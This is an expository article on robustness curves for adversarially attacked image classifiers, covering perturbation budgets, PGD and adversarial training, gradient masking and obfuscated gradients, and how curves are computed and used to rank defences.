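# Accuracy curves across perturbation budgets as a test of gradient masking in adversarial defences

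## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

A robustness curve plots an image classifier's accuracy under attack against the size of the change that the attacker may make to each image. Researchers use these curves to test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. An attack on a defended model may fail because no harmful change of the permitted size exists, or because the attack missed one that does. The second kind of failure is the usual result of a property called gradient masking. Evaluators try to tell the two apart by permitting larger and larger changes and checking whether accuracy falls as it should.

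### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration of an adversarial attack. They attacked GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by shifting the pixel values of a photograph of a panda by 0.007, some up and some down. This is a single step on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file, too small for anyone to see. GoogLeNet then classified the photograph as a gibbon, according to the caption in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

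The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Stating a budget requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change spread over thousands of pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, eight times the shift that fooled GoogLeNet, an attacker may move a value of 120 in the panda photograph anywhere from 112 to 128, and may change every other value by up to 8 at the same time.

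The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change instead of the largest single change. In an image with 10,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 100 × 8/255, or about 3.14. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3.14 could make that change, or could turn only nine values from black to white. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm.

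Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow and colleagues put it down to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose part of a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is still only ε, but its effect grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this reasoning to a whole network in one step:

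$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, which is high when the model does badly on the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

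### Adversarial training and PGD

The obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did so on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the model's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimisation over a maximisation:

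$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ in the permitted set S that maximises the loss on a given image. In the outer problem, the defender chooses parameters that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data. If the defender could drive that loss to nearly zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model. In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so defenders use an attack to approximate the maximum.

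Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\right)$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and Π returns the result to the permitted region. Suppose a pixel value is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The permitted range is then 112 to 128, and PGD starts from a random point inside it, say 127. If the gradient there shows that the loss rises with this value, the step takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. The attack updates all the other values in the same way at the same time, then computes a new gradient at the new image. If the gradient for a value is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the value stays where it is, because PGD uses only the gradient to choose a direction.

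Two datasets and two budgets dominate this literature. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so they tolerate large changes. Mądry and colleagues trained on them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 of the 255 steps) and ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour pictures in ten classes, they used a budget of 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes perturbations within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried at the training budgets, the MNIST model kept an accuracy of 89.3% and the CIFAR-10 model 45.8%.

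These figures are estimates of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no permitted perturbation can cause the model to misclassify. A poor attack makes the estimate too high, sometimes by a wide margin. Mądry and colleagues also trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on examples from the one-step attack alone. It scored 95.1% against that attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% against PGD. They attribute this to overfitting to the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces.

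### Gradient masking

A model can also defeat PGD itself without being robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version often work on the original. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) adds that a gradient can be useless because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes masking as leaving the decision boundary, where the label changes, near the image and only turning the gradient away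 from it, whereas in a robust model the boundary lies farther from the image.

Papernot and colleagues got around masking by attacking a substitute, a second network trained to imitate the target's predictions. They adversarially trained one target at a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, adversarial examples computed from the target's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on the substitute succeeded 38.54%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model did worse than one working from a copy, which makes sense only if the model's own gradients were misleading.

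Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied gradient masking caused by the defence's design rather than learned by the model in training. They call these cases obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence includes an operation without a usable derivative or suffers from numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so a small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255) without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the model unchanged in the forward direction but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. They call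 this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Shattering can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data and traces them to floating-point arithmetic in models whose outputs had saturated at complete confidence in one class.

Stochastic gradients arise when the defence randomises the network or the input, so that a gradient computed under one random draw poorly predicts the gradient under the next. One ImageNet defence rescaled each image to a random size and padded it at random. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0.0% by optimising over the distribution of transformations instead of a few fixed ones.

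Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next evaluation. This is equivalent to running an extremely deep network, and a gradient passing back through it can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classification, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. An attack that approximated the gradient instead of unrolling the process reduced this to 9%.

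Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions set out in each paper. The other two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which retained 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a closely related method.

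### The warning signs and the budget test

Each of these attacks took work tailored to the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore also listed behaviours that should make an evaluator suspicious before anyone builds a special attack:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, do better than white-box attacks, which have full access.
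- Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget (100,000 points or more) turns up adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not.
- Increasing the budget does not increase success.

They add that the list may not fit every case of masked gradients.

Two of the five concern the budget. An unbounded attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image, so any surviving accuracy points to a fault in the attack. Success should also grow with the budget, since a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. Athalye and colleagues expect a significantly larger budget to bring significantly more success, so the absence of a decline is not enough. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a recent breach of this rule, in which the results of a PGD variant on one network did not change monotonically as the budget grew.

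Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the two signs into instructions. Mądry and colleagues had already plotted accuracy against budget for their own models, and the 2019 guidelines recommend such a plot as standard practice. Under these guidelines, the evaluator should verify that a larger budget strictly increases the attack's success rate, and should extend the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image. A separate item says that accuracy at high distortion should reach the level of random guessing, which is 10% rather than zero for ten equally common classes, so the guidelines are slightly inconsistent about where the curve should end. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient, because an ineffective defence might pass them all and some of the strongest defences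 then known did not.

Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, complain that current benchmarks still score models at a single budget, although guidelines have long recommended the complete curve. Budget checks have become routine in papers that propose or test a particular model. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), on quantum attention models, claims robustness only if a PGD attack with a budget of 3, twenty times the budget under test, succeeds and the reported loss never falls as the budget grows. All 50 of its test cases passed. However, the second check is weak, because the reported loss at each budget carries over the best perturbations from smaller budgets and so cannot fall. The loss rose steadily in 35 of the 40 separate PGD runs behind the reported figures.

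Authors draw two different conclusions from these plots. One is that a plateau, a range of budgets over which accuracy stays nearly constant above zero, indicates masking. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) states a version of this as a rule: masking occurs if accuracy does not approach zero for a large enough perturbation. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, found such a curve when testing image compression as a defence. With a compression model called Hyperprior in front of the classifier, accuracy was 79.20% on unaltered images and still 77.84% under 400 steps of PGD at 16/255. They attributed this to masking and, as support, showed that the attack was about as ineffective when they replaced the model's gradient with random noise (76.58% accuracy).

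The other conclusion is that a defence whose accuracy falls to zero is not masking gradients. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks its own defence for all five warning signs. Accuracy under PGD was 44.83% at a budget of 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255, and it reached 0% in the test meant to represent an unbounded attack. From these results and the other three checks, the paper concludes that the defence does not use gradient masking. Räber and colleagues argue more cautiously that if a model consistently fails at large budgets, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be genuine.

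The claim that a plateau in accuracy indicates masking does not imply that a fall to zero rules it out, nor the reverse. The first claim is wrong if a curve can flatten for some other reason, and the second is wrong if PGD can miss adversarial examples at 8/255 and still succeed on every image at 64/255.

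## What a robustness curve measures and how it is computed

Accuracy under PGD depends on both the model and the attack, so either could cause a flat stretch in the accuracy curve. To tell which, an evaluator needs a definition of the curve that does not involve any attack, and must know whether accuracy measured with a real attack can lie above or below that curve.

### The true curve

Take the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a test image x, and write d\*(x) for its size in the chosen norm. If the model already mislabels the unaltered image, d\*(x) is zero. The true curve gives the share of images for which d\*(x) is larger than the budget. For a test set D, Scionis and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

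$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{I}\left[d^*(x) > \varepsilon\right]$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At a budget of zero, the curve equals the model's ordinary accuracy.

The true curve cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Between any two budgets, the curve falls by the share of images whose smallest adversarial perturbation lies between them. A plateau in the true curve therefore means that no images, or almost none, have their smallest adversarial perturbation in that range.

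With a finite test set, the curve is a staircase, and each image accounts for one step. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images per model, so each image changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* attacks 20 examples per trained model, so each example changes accuracy by 5 points and short flat stretches are unavoidable.

The name "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise with the budget. The paper also defines a margin curve, which counts every image whose prediction the attacker can change, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A margin curve therefore starts at zero even for a model that misclassifies many unperturbed images.

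Göpfert and colleagues were mainly interested in how the curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, which labels an image by the sign of w·x + b, they show that the distance from an image to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a norm of w. For ℓ∞ distance, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for ℓ2 distance, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Changing the norm multiplies every image's distance by the same constant, so the curve stretches or shrinks without changing shape.

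When the decision boundary is curved, a model's robustness curve can have a plateau in one norm but not in another. In one of their examples, every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary in two dimensions. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, then drops to zero at once. The same points lie at various ℓ∞ distances from the parabola, so accuracy under ℓ∞ attack falls in several steps.

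### Upper and lower bounds

Finding d\*(x) exactly for a complex model takes a great deal of computation and may be intractable, according to Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. Evaluators use attacks instead. A successful attack finds a perturbation that fools the model, but the smallest perturbation that does so can be much smaller. If d(x) is the size of the perturbation found, then d(x) ≥ d\*(x) for every image, so replacing d\*(x) with d(x) in the formula gives a measured curve that lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

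Certification gives a lower bound on the true curve. For each image, a certification method tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which it succeeds. The method can fail to find a proof even when no adversarial example exists, so certified accuracy can be too low but never too high. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, states that certified figures often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models trained without certification. Carlini and colleagues note that a proof usually covers only the images tested, not new ones.

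Suppose a measured curve stays at 20% from 12/255 to 39/255. This shows only that the true curve lies at or below 20% over this range. The true curve might be flat at 20%, flat at zero, or falling throughout. If certified accuracy at 39/255 were also 20%, the true curve would have to be flat at 20%. Without such a certificate, the plateau describes the attack's results and may not be present in the true curve.

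The same caution applies when comparing two defences. One defence's measured curve can lie above the other's even if its true curve lies below, because each measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one and the attack may have missed more adversarial examples on one model than on the other.

### An example with five images

Suppose a model classifies five unaltered images correctly, and an attack finds one adversarial perturbation for each image, with sizes 2, 3, 9, 12 and 40 in units of 1/255. At a budget of 8, the attacker can use the perturbations of sizes 2 and 3, so the model still classifies three of the five images correctly and its measured accuracy is 60%. At a budget of 16, the attacker can use every perturbation except the one of size 40, so accuracy is 20%. Accuracy stays at 20% from a budget of 12 until the budget reaches 40, where it drops to zero.

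Now suppose a better attack finds the same perturbations for the first four images but one of size 5 for the last.

| Budget (in 255ths) | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, better attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 16 | 20% | 0% |
| 32 | 20% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

The better attack removes the plateau and lowers the model's accuracy at a budget of 8 from 60% to 40%. Both curves end at zero, but the new one reaches it at a budget of 12. The original attack's failure on a single image therefore caused both the long plateau at large budgets and the overestimate at 8, the budget most people would quote.

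Correcting the mistake lowers the median perturbation size, the budget at which half the images are misclassified, from 9 to 5. The mean falls further, from 13.2 to 6.2, because the one bad value of 40 had made up more than half of the total. The mean also equals the area under the whole accuracy curve, since each image contributes a strip with a height of one fifth and a length equal to its perturbation size.

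An attack can be useful without being better on every image. A third attack might find perturbations of size 20, 3, 9, 12 and 5 for the five images. On its own it leaves 60% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 20% at 16, the same as the original attack. But if the evaluator takes the smaller of the two attacks' perturbations for each image, accuracy is 40% at 8 and zero at 16. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image worst case in place of the accuracy under the single attack that does best on average.

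### Computing the curve

The most direct method is to run PGD again at every budget. PGD searches for a high loss within a fixed region, not for a small perturbation, so a run at 16/255 gives little information about 8/255. The evaluator therefore has to run a full attack at each budget, and the results do not show the exact budget between two tested values at which an image is first misclassified.

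The attack's settings must also change with the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to the distortion allowed and inversely proportional to the step size. The CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of 2/255, can move a pixel value by at most 14/255 from its starting point. This covers much of the permitted range at a budget of 8/255 but only a small part of it at 64/255. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* avoids this problem by making each of its ten steps a quarter of the budget, so the steps always add up to 2.5 times the budget.

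An evaluator can save work by using a binary search to find each image's critical budget, the smallest at which the attack succeeds. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) obtains its curves this way. If budgets range from 0 to 64 (in 255ths), the first run uses 32. The next uses 16 if the attack succeeded and 48 if it failed. Six runs narrow the critical budget to within 1/255, whereas testing every whole-number budget would take 64 runs.

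Binary search relies on the attack succeeding at every budget above the critical one. A perfect attack would do so, but PGD may not. Suppose PGD can fool the model at a budget of 8 but fails at 32. The search will then move up to 48 and never try 8, and the image will enter the curve with a perturbation size above 32. That size is still a valid upper bound on the critical budget, but a loose one.

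Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest adversarial perturbation directly:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Here f(x + δ) is the model's label for the perturbed image, which must also remain a valid image. One run returns one perturbation size per image. The evaluator sorts these sizes to find the accuracy at every budget from that single run, which is why Carlini and colleagues call this approach computationally efficient.

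Scionis and colleagues turned a variant of PGD into an attack of this kind, called APGD_min. It starts with a radius based on a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, then takes projected gradient steps within that radius. If a step produces an adversarial example, the attack shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far; otherwise it enlarges the radius. These adjustments to the radius get smaller as the run goes on. At set checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from its best adversarial example.

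The settings of minimum-norm attacks matter too. For their ℓ2 curves, Risse and colleagues used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that balances the size of the perturbation against the confidence of the misclassification. A constant sets this balance, and the attack searches for a good value by binary search. Increasing the number of search steps from the default, 5, to 10 gave better results.

The usual minimum-norm attacks do not solve the problem of gradient masking, because they rely on the model's gradients just as PGD does. If those gradients are useless, the attack returns a perturbation larger than the true minimum, or finds none.

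### Carrying successes forward

When an evaluator runs PGD separately at each budget, the measured accuracy can rise as the budget grows, even though the true curve never does. On the five images, PGD might leave 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 80% at 16/255. The run at 16/255 would then have failed on at least one image that the run at 8/255 had broken, even though the perturbation that broke it is also within the larger budget.

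The evaluator can easily correct this by keeping a perturbation that succeeds at 8/255 as a candidate at 16/255, where it is also permitted, and counting the image as misclassified. Accuracy at 16/255 then falls to 60% or lower. *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, the 2026 audit of quantum attention models, applies this correction at each of its budgets and describes it as bookkeeping, not smoothing. That description is fair because the corrected figure uses a real adversarial example and lies closer to the true curve.

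The correction also removes evidence, because the resulting curve passes the monotonicity check however badly the optimiser performs. Binary search and minimum-norm attacks have the same effect, because they assign each image a single perturbation size, and the share of images for which that size exceeds a threshold cannot grow as the threshold increases.

The audit therefore keeps the uncorrected PGD runs as well. The corrected figures alone would not have shown the five runs in which the loss did not rise steadily. The evidence is thin because the audit made this check on only one example per trained model. Its attacks also used no random restarts, so ordinary convergence failures could explain the five exceptions. Keeping both versions requires no extra runs, since the evaluator must do the separate runs before combining them.

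### Crossing curves

Much of the literature on robustness curves uses them to rank defences rather than to detect gradient masking. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared 16 defences under 15 attacks using curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, on the grounds that accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect how a defence behaves.

Risse and colleagues showed that the choice can matter a lot. They reported errors for five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The table below shows these errors converted to accuracies.

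| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255. At 8/255 it ranks last among the four methods intended to produce robust models, though only one point behind the next. All three budgets are within the range CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so a researcher could present adversarial training as the best or the worst of the four without reporting a false number.

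Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no general limit to such reversals. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first has lower error at every budget in one set and higher error at every budget in the other. Their construction places data points on a line, which each classifier divides at a different place. Near each division is a separate group of data points, far from the other division. The two groups determine the two curves independently, so the data points can be spaced to make the curves cross as often as desired.

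Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single perturbation budget, five at a handful, and only five across a wide range.

Six years later, Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in much stronger defences. They tested 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, and ranked them at ten budgets using AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

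At the CIFAR-10 leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a defence trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets their curves cross and the second model leads. Reversals beyond the standard budget seem to be rarer under ℓ∞, where Scionis and colleagues observed only one such pair. Because true curves can cross, a change of rank at large budgets is not in itself a sign that either model is masking gradients.

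### Area measures and the gap to the best known attack

If no single budget is enough, one alternative is to average over many. Scionis and colleagues use the area under the measured curve:

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here ρ_a is the curve measured with attack a. To set the upper limit ε_min, the evaluator uses a pool of attacks and takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. The curve built from these sizes is the attack frontier, and ε_min is the budget at which it reaches zero. On a given model, a smaller area means a stronger attack.

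The gap between an attack and the frontier gives a score called the Attack Optimality Index, a version of a measure introduced in *AttackBench* (2024):

$$\mathrm{AOI}_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_{a^*}}$$

Here, ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images and a\* stands for the frontier. The product ρ(0)ε_min is the area that would remain if the attack had no effect. The score is therefore the area the attack removed divided by the area the best known perturbations removed.

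In the five-image example, if the pool contains the original attack and the better one, the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 12, and the area below it is 6.2. The area under the original attack's curve up to that budget is 7.6, so the attack's score is (12 − 7.6)/(12 − 6.2), or about 0.76. A low score indicates a weak attack, but the length of the false plateau doesn't affect the score. The score would be the same if the original attack had found a perturbation of 400 for the last image instead of 40, because the integral stops at 12.

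Scionis and colleagues used the index to divide a limited number of queries among seven minimum-norm attacks, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. At each stage, their algorithm gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average score most per query. They built the combinations on 17 defences and tested them on another 13. With 12,000 queries, the combinations scored an average of 98.9% on those 13 under ℓ1 and 99.6% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On the complete curve, the combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, so they estimated its curve by joining ten points with straight lines. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average.

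A score of 99.6% means that the combination came close to the pool's best result, but it isn't evidence that the pool itself was close to the true curve. If every attack in the pool missed the same small perturbation, the frontier would miss it too.

Comparing models by the area under the curve also requires care. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that the area depends on accuracy without any attack, so a model that is more accurate on unperturbed inputs starts with an advantage. The area also depends on the range of budgets. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) divides the area by the width of the range to get an average accuracy, but this average still depends on where the range ends.

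*When Normalization Selects the Sign* gives an example in which this choice decides the result. It compares a model with and without a part that shrinks the inputs before they reach the quantum circuit. Over budgets up to 0.15, average accuracy was 0.395 with this part and 0.359 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A perturbation of a given size can affect the circuit more if nothing shrinks it first, so the audit also compared the two versions at equal bounds on the disturbance reaching the circuit. This reduced the largest budget for the version without the part to about 0.059, and its average accuracy rose to 0.539. That version now had the higher average accuracy, and the difference was significant.

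Scionis and colleagues rank defences over a common range, which they set with a second frontier. For each image, they take the largest perturbation size measured on any of the models, as though a single ideal model resisted every image as well as the best real one. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is its area divided by the ideal model's area. Of the two CIFAR-10 models that were 11 points apart at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the one that was behind scores 60.4% and the other 59.5%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such an average does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

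They also propose a way to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the user can reject the new defence, since further queries can only lower its curve. This reasoning is sound if the established curve is accurate. But that curve is also an upper bound, and if the established defence masks its gradients, the user may reject the more robust model.

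Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that rely on obfuscated gradients, because it contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model. Such a defence could also distort the other scores, because its inflated perturbation sizes would raise the ideal curve against which the ranking measures every model. However, their method needs only a perturbation size for each image, so an evaluator could add gradient-free attacks to the pool.

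## How accuracy falls beyond the training budget

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss at one perturbation budget and does not directly train it to resist larger perturbations, so accuracy should fall once the attacker exceeds that budget. The speed of the fall matters for detecting gradient masking, because an evaluator can call a curve suspiciously flat only by comparing it with the curves of models that have stayed robust under many attacks, most of which are adversarially trained models. Much of the detailed evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 models trained between 2017 and 2021. Later defences are much stronger, so these older results are now more useful for the shape of the curve than for its height.

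### MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared

Mądry and colleagues attacked their models at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.4 on MNIST, where the training budget was 0.3, and up to 30/255 on CIFAR-10, where it was 8/255. At every budget they ran 100 PGD steps, each 2.5% of the budget. Together the steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other. Below the training budget, both models were at least as accurate as at the training budget. Just beyond it, the MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the CIFAR-10 model's declined smoothly.

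Mądry and colleagues published these curves only as plots. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives figures for accuracy under 200 steps of PGD for models trained by the same method. The MNIST model's accuracy was 98% on unaltered images, 91% at its training budget of 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 87% on unaltered images, 53% at its training budget of 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

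The MNIST model lost 76 points of accuracy when the perturbation budget rose to a third beyond the training budget, while the CIFAR-10 model lost 35 when the budget doubled. The curves also differ within the training budget. The MNIST curve is nearly flat, losing only 7 points between 0 and 0.3, and then drops sharply. The CIFAR-10 curve slopes downwards from the start, losing 34 points between 0 and 8/255.

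Mądry and colleagues suggest a cause for the cliff. They examined the first layer of their MNIST model, which has 32 filters, and found that it used only three. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so its output was

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

where x is one pixel value, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a filter ignores every pixel value below a threshold. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.35. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, and the filter's output stays at zero. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise it to 0.4 and get an output of 0.05, and can do the same to every other black pixel in the image. A threshold that blocks the whole attack at one budget can thus fail everywhere at a slightly larger one.

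Thresholds alone do not make a model robust. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. But thresholds suit MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. CIFAR-10's colour values are spread over the whole range, which may be why accuracy there falls more gradually.

### A misleading ℓ2 curve

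Mądry and colleagues also attacked the MNIST model under the ℓ2 norm, which they had not trained it to resist. PGD found no adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5. Their paper includes digits changed by an ℓ2 distance of at most 4 that people would also misread, so the model could hardly be as robust as the curve implied.

The latest version of their paper, from September 2019, states that PGD overestimates the model's ℓ2 robustness. It tentatively attributes this to the threshold filters. Below the threshold, a filter's output is constant, so its gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. An ℓ2 attacker could use the budget to raise a few black pixels far above the threshold, but PGD can't detect this from the gradient at the original image.

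To test the curve, Mądry and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, for 2,000 steps. The model was significantly less robust to this attack than to PGD. It was still more robust under ℓ2 than a model trained without adversarial examples.

A single model produced an ℓ∞ curve that fell as expected and an ℓ2 curve that stayed high because the attack had failed. An attack that works at large budgets in one norm may not work in another.

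### Eight CIFAR-10 defences

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* measured curves for eight CIFAR-10 models. Only two were adversarially trained with an iterative attack, both with a training budget of 8/255. One used the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used a variant called TRADES.

The table gives results under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random starting point. Each attack took 20 steps, each 0.15 times the budget. The last column is the median perturbation size, where the curve passes 50%.

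| Model | Unaltered images | At 8/255 | Median perturbation (in 255ths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 9.4 |
| Certified training at 2/255 | 66.3% | 34.3% | 4.1 |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 4.6 |
| Ensemble trained for diverse predictions | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.0 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.2% | 2.0 |
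| Penalty on small adversarial perturbations | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.3 |

Under iterative attacks, the accuracy of all eight models fell to zero as the budget grew, but the curves differed in shape. The ensemble and the compression defence both fell below 50% at about 2/255, but at 8/255 the ensemble kept nearly four times as much accuracy. Of the two adversarially trained models, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The models range from a five-layer network to much larger ones, so the table does not isolate the effect of each defence.

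For defences that obscure their gradients, the benchmark's attacks used an approximation or an average over random draws in place of the true gradient. Some of the curves would have looked very different without suitable attacks. Against NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, the model with random noise kept 79.7% accuracy at 8/255, and its median perturbation rose from 4.6/255 to about 75/255. According to the benchmark, the model's random predictions made the gradient estimates useless.

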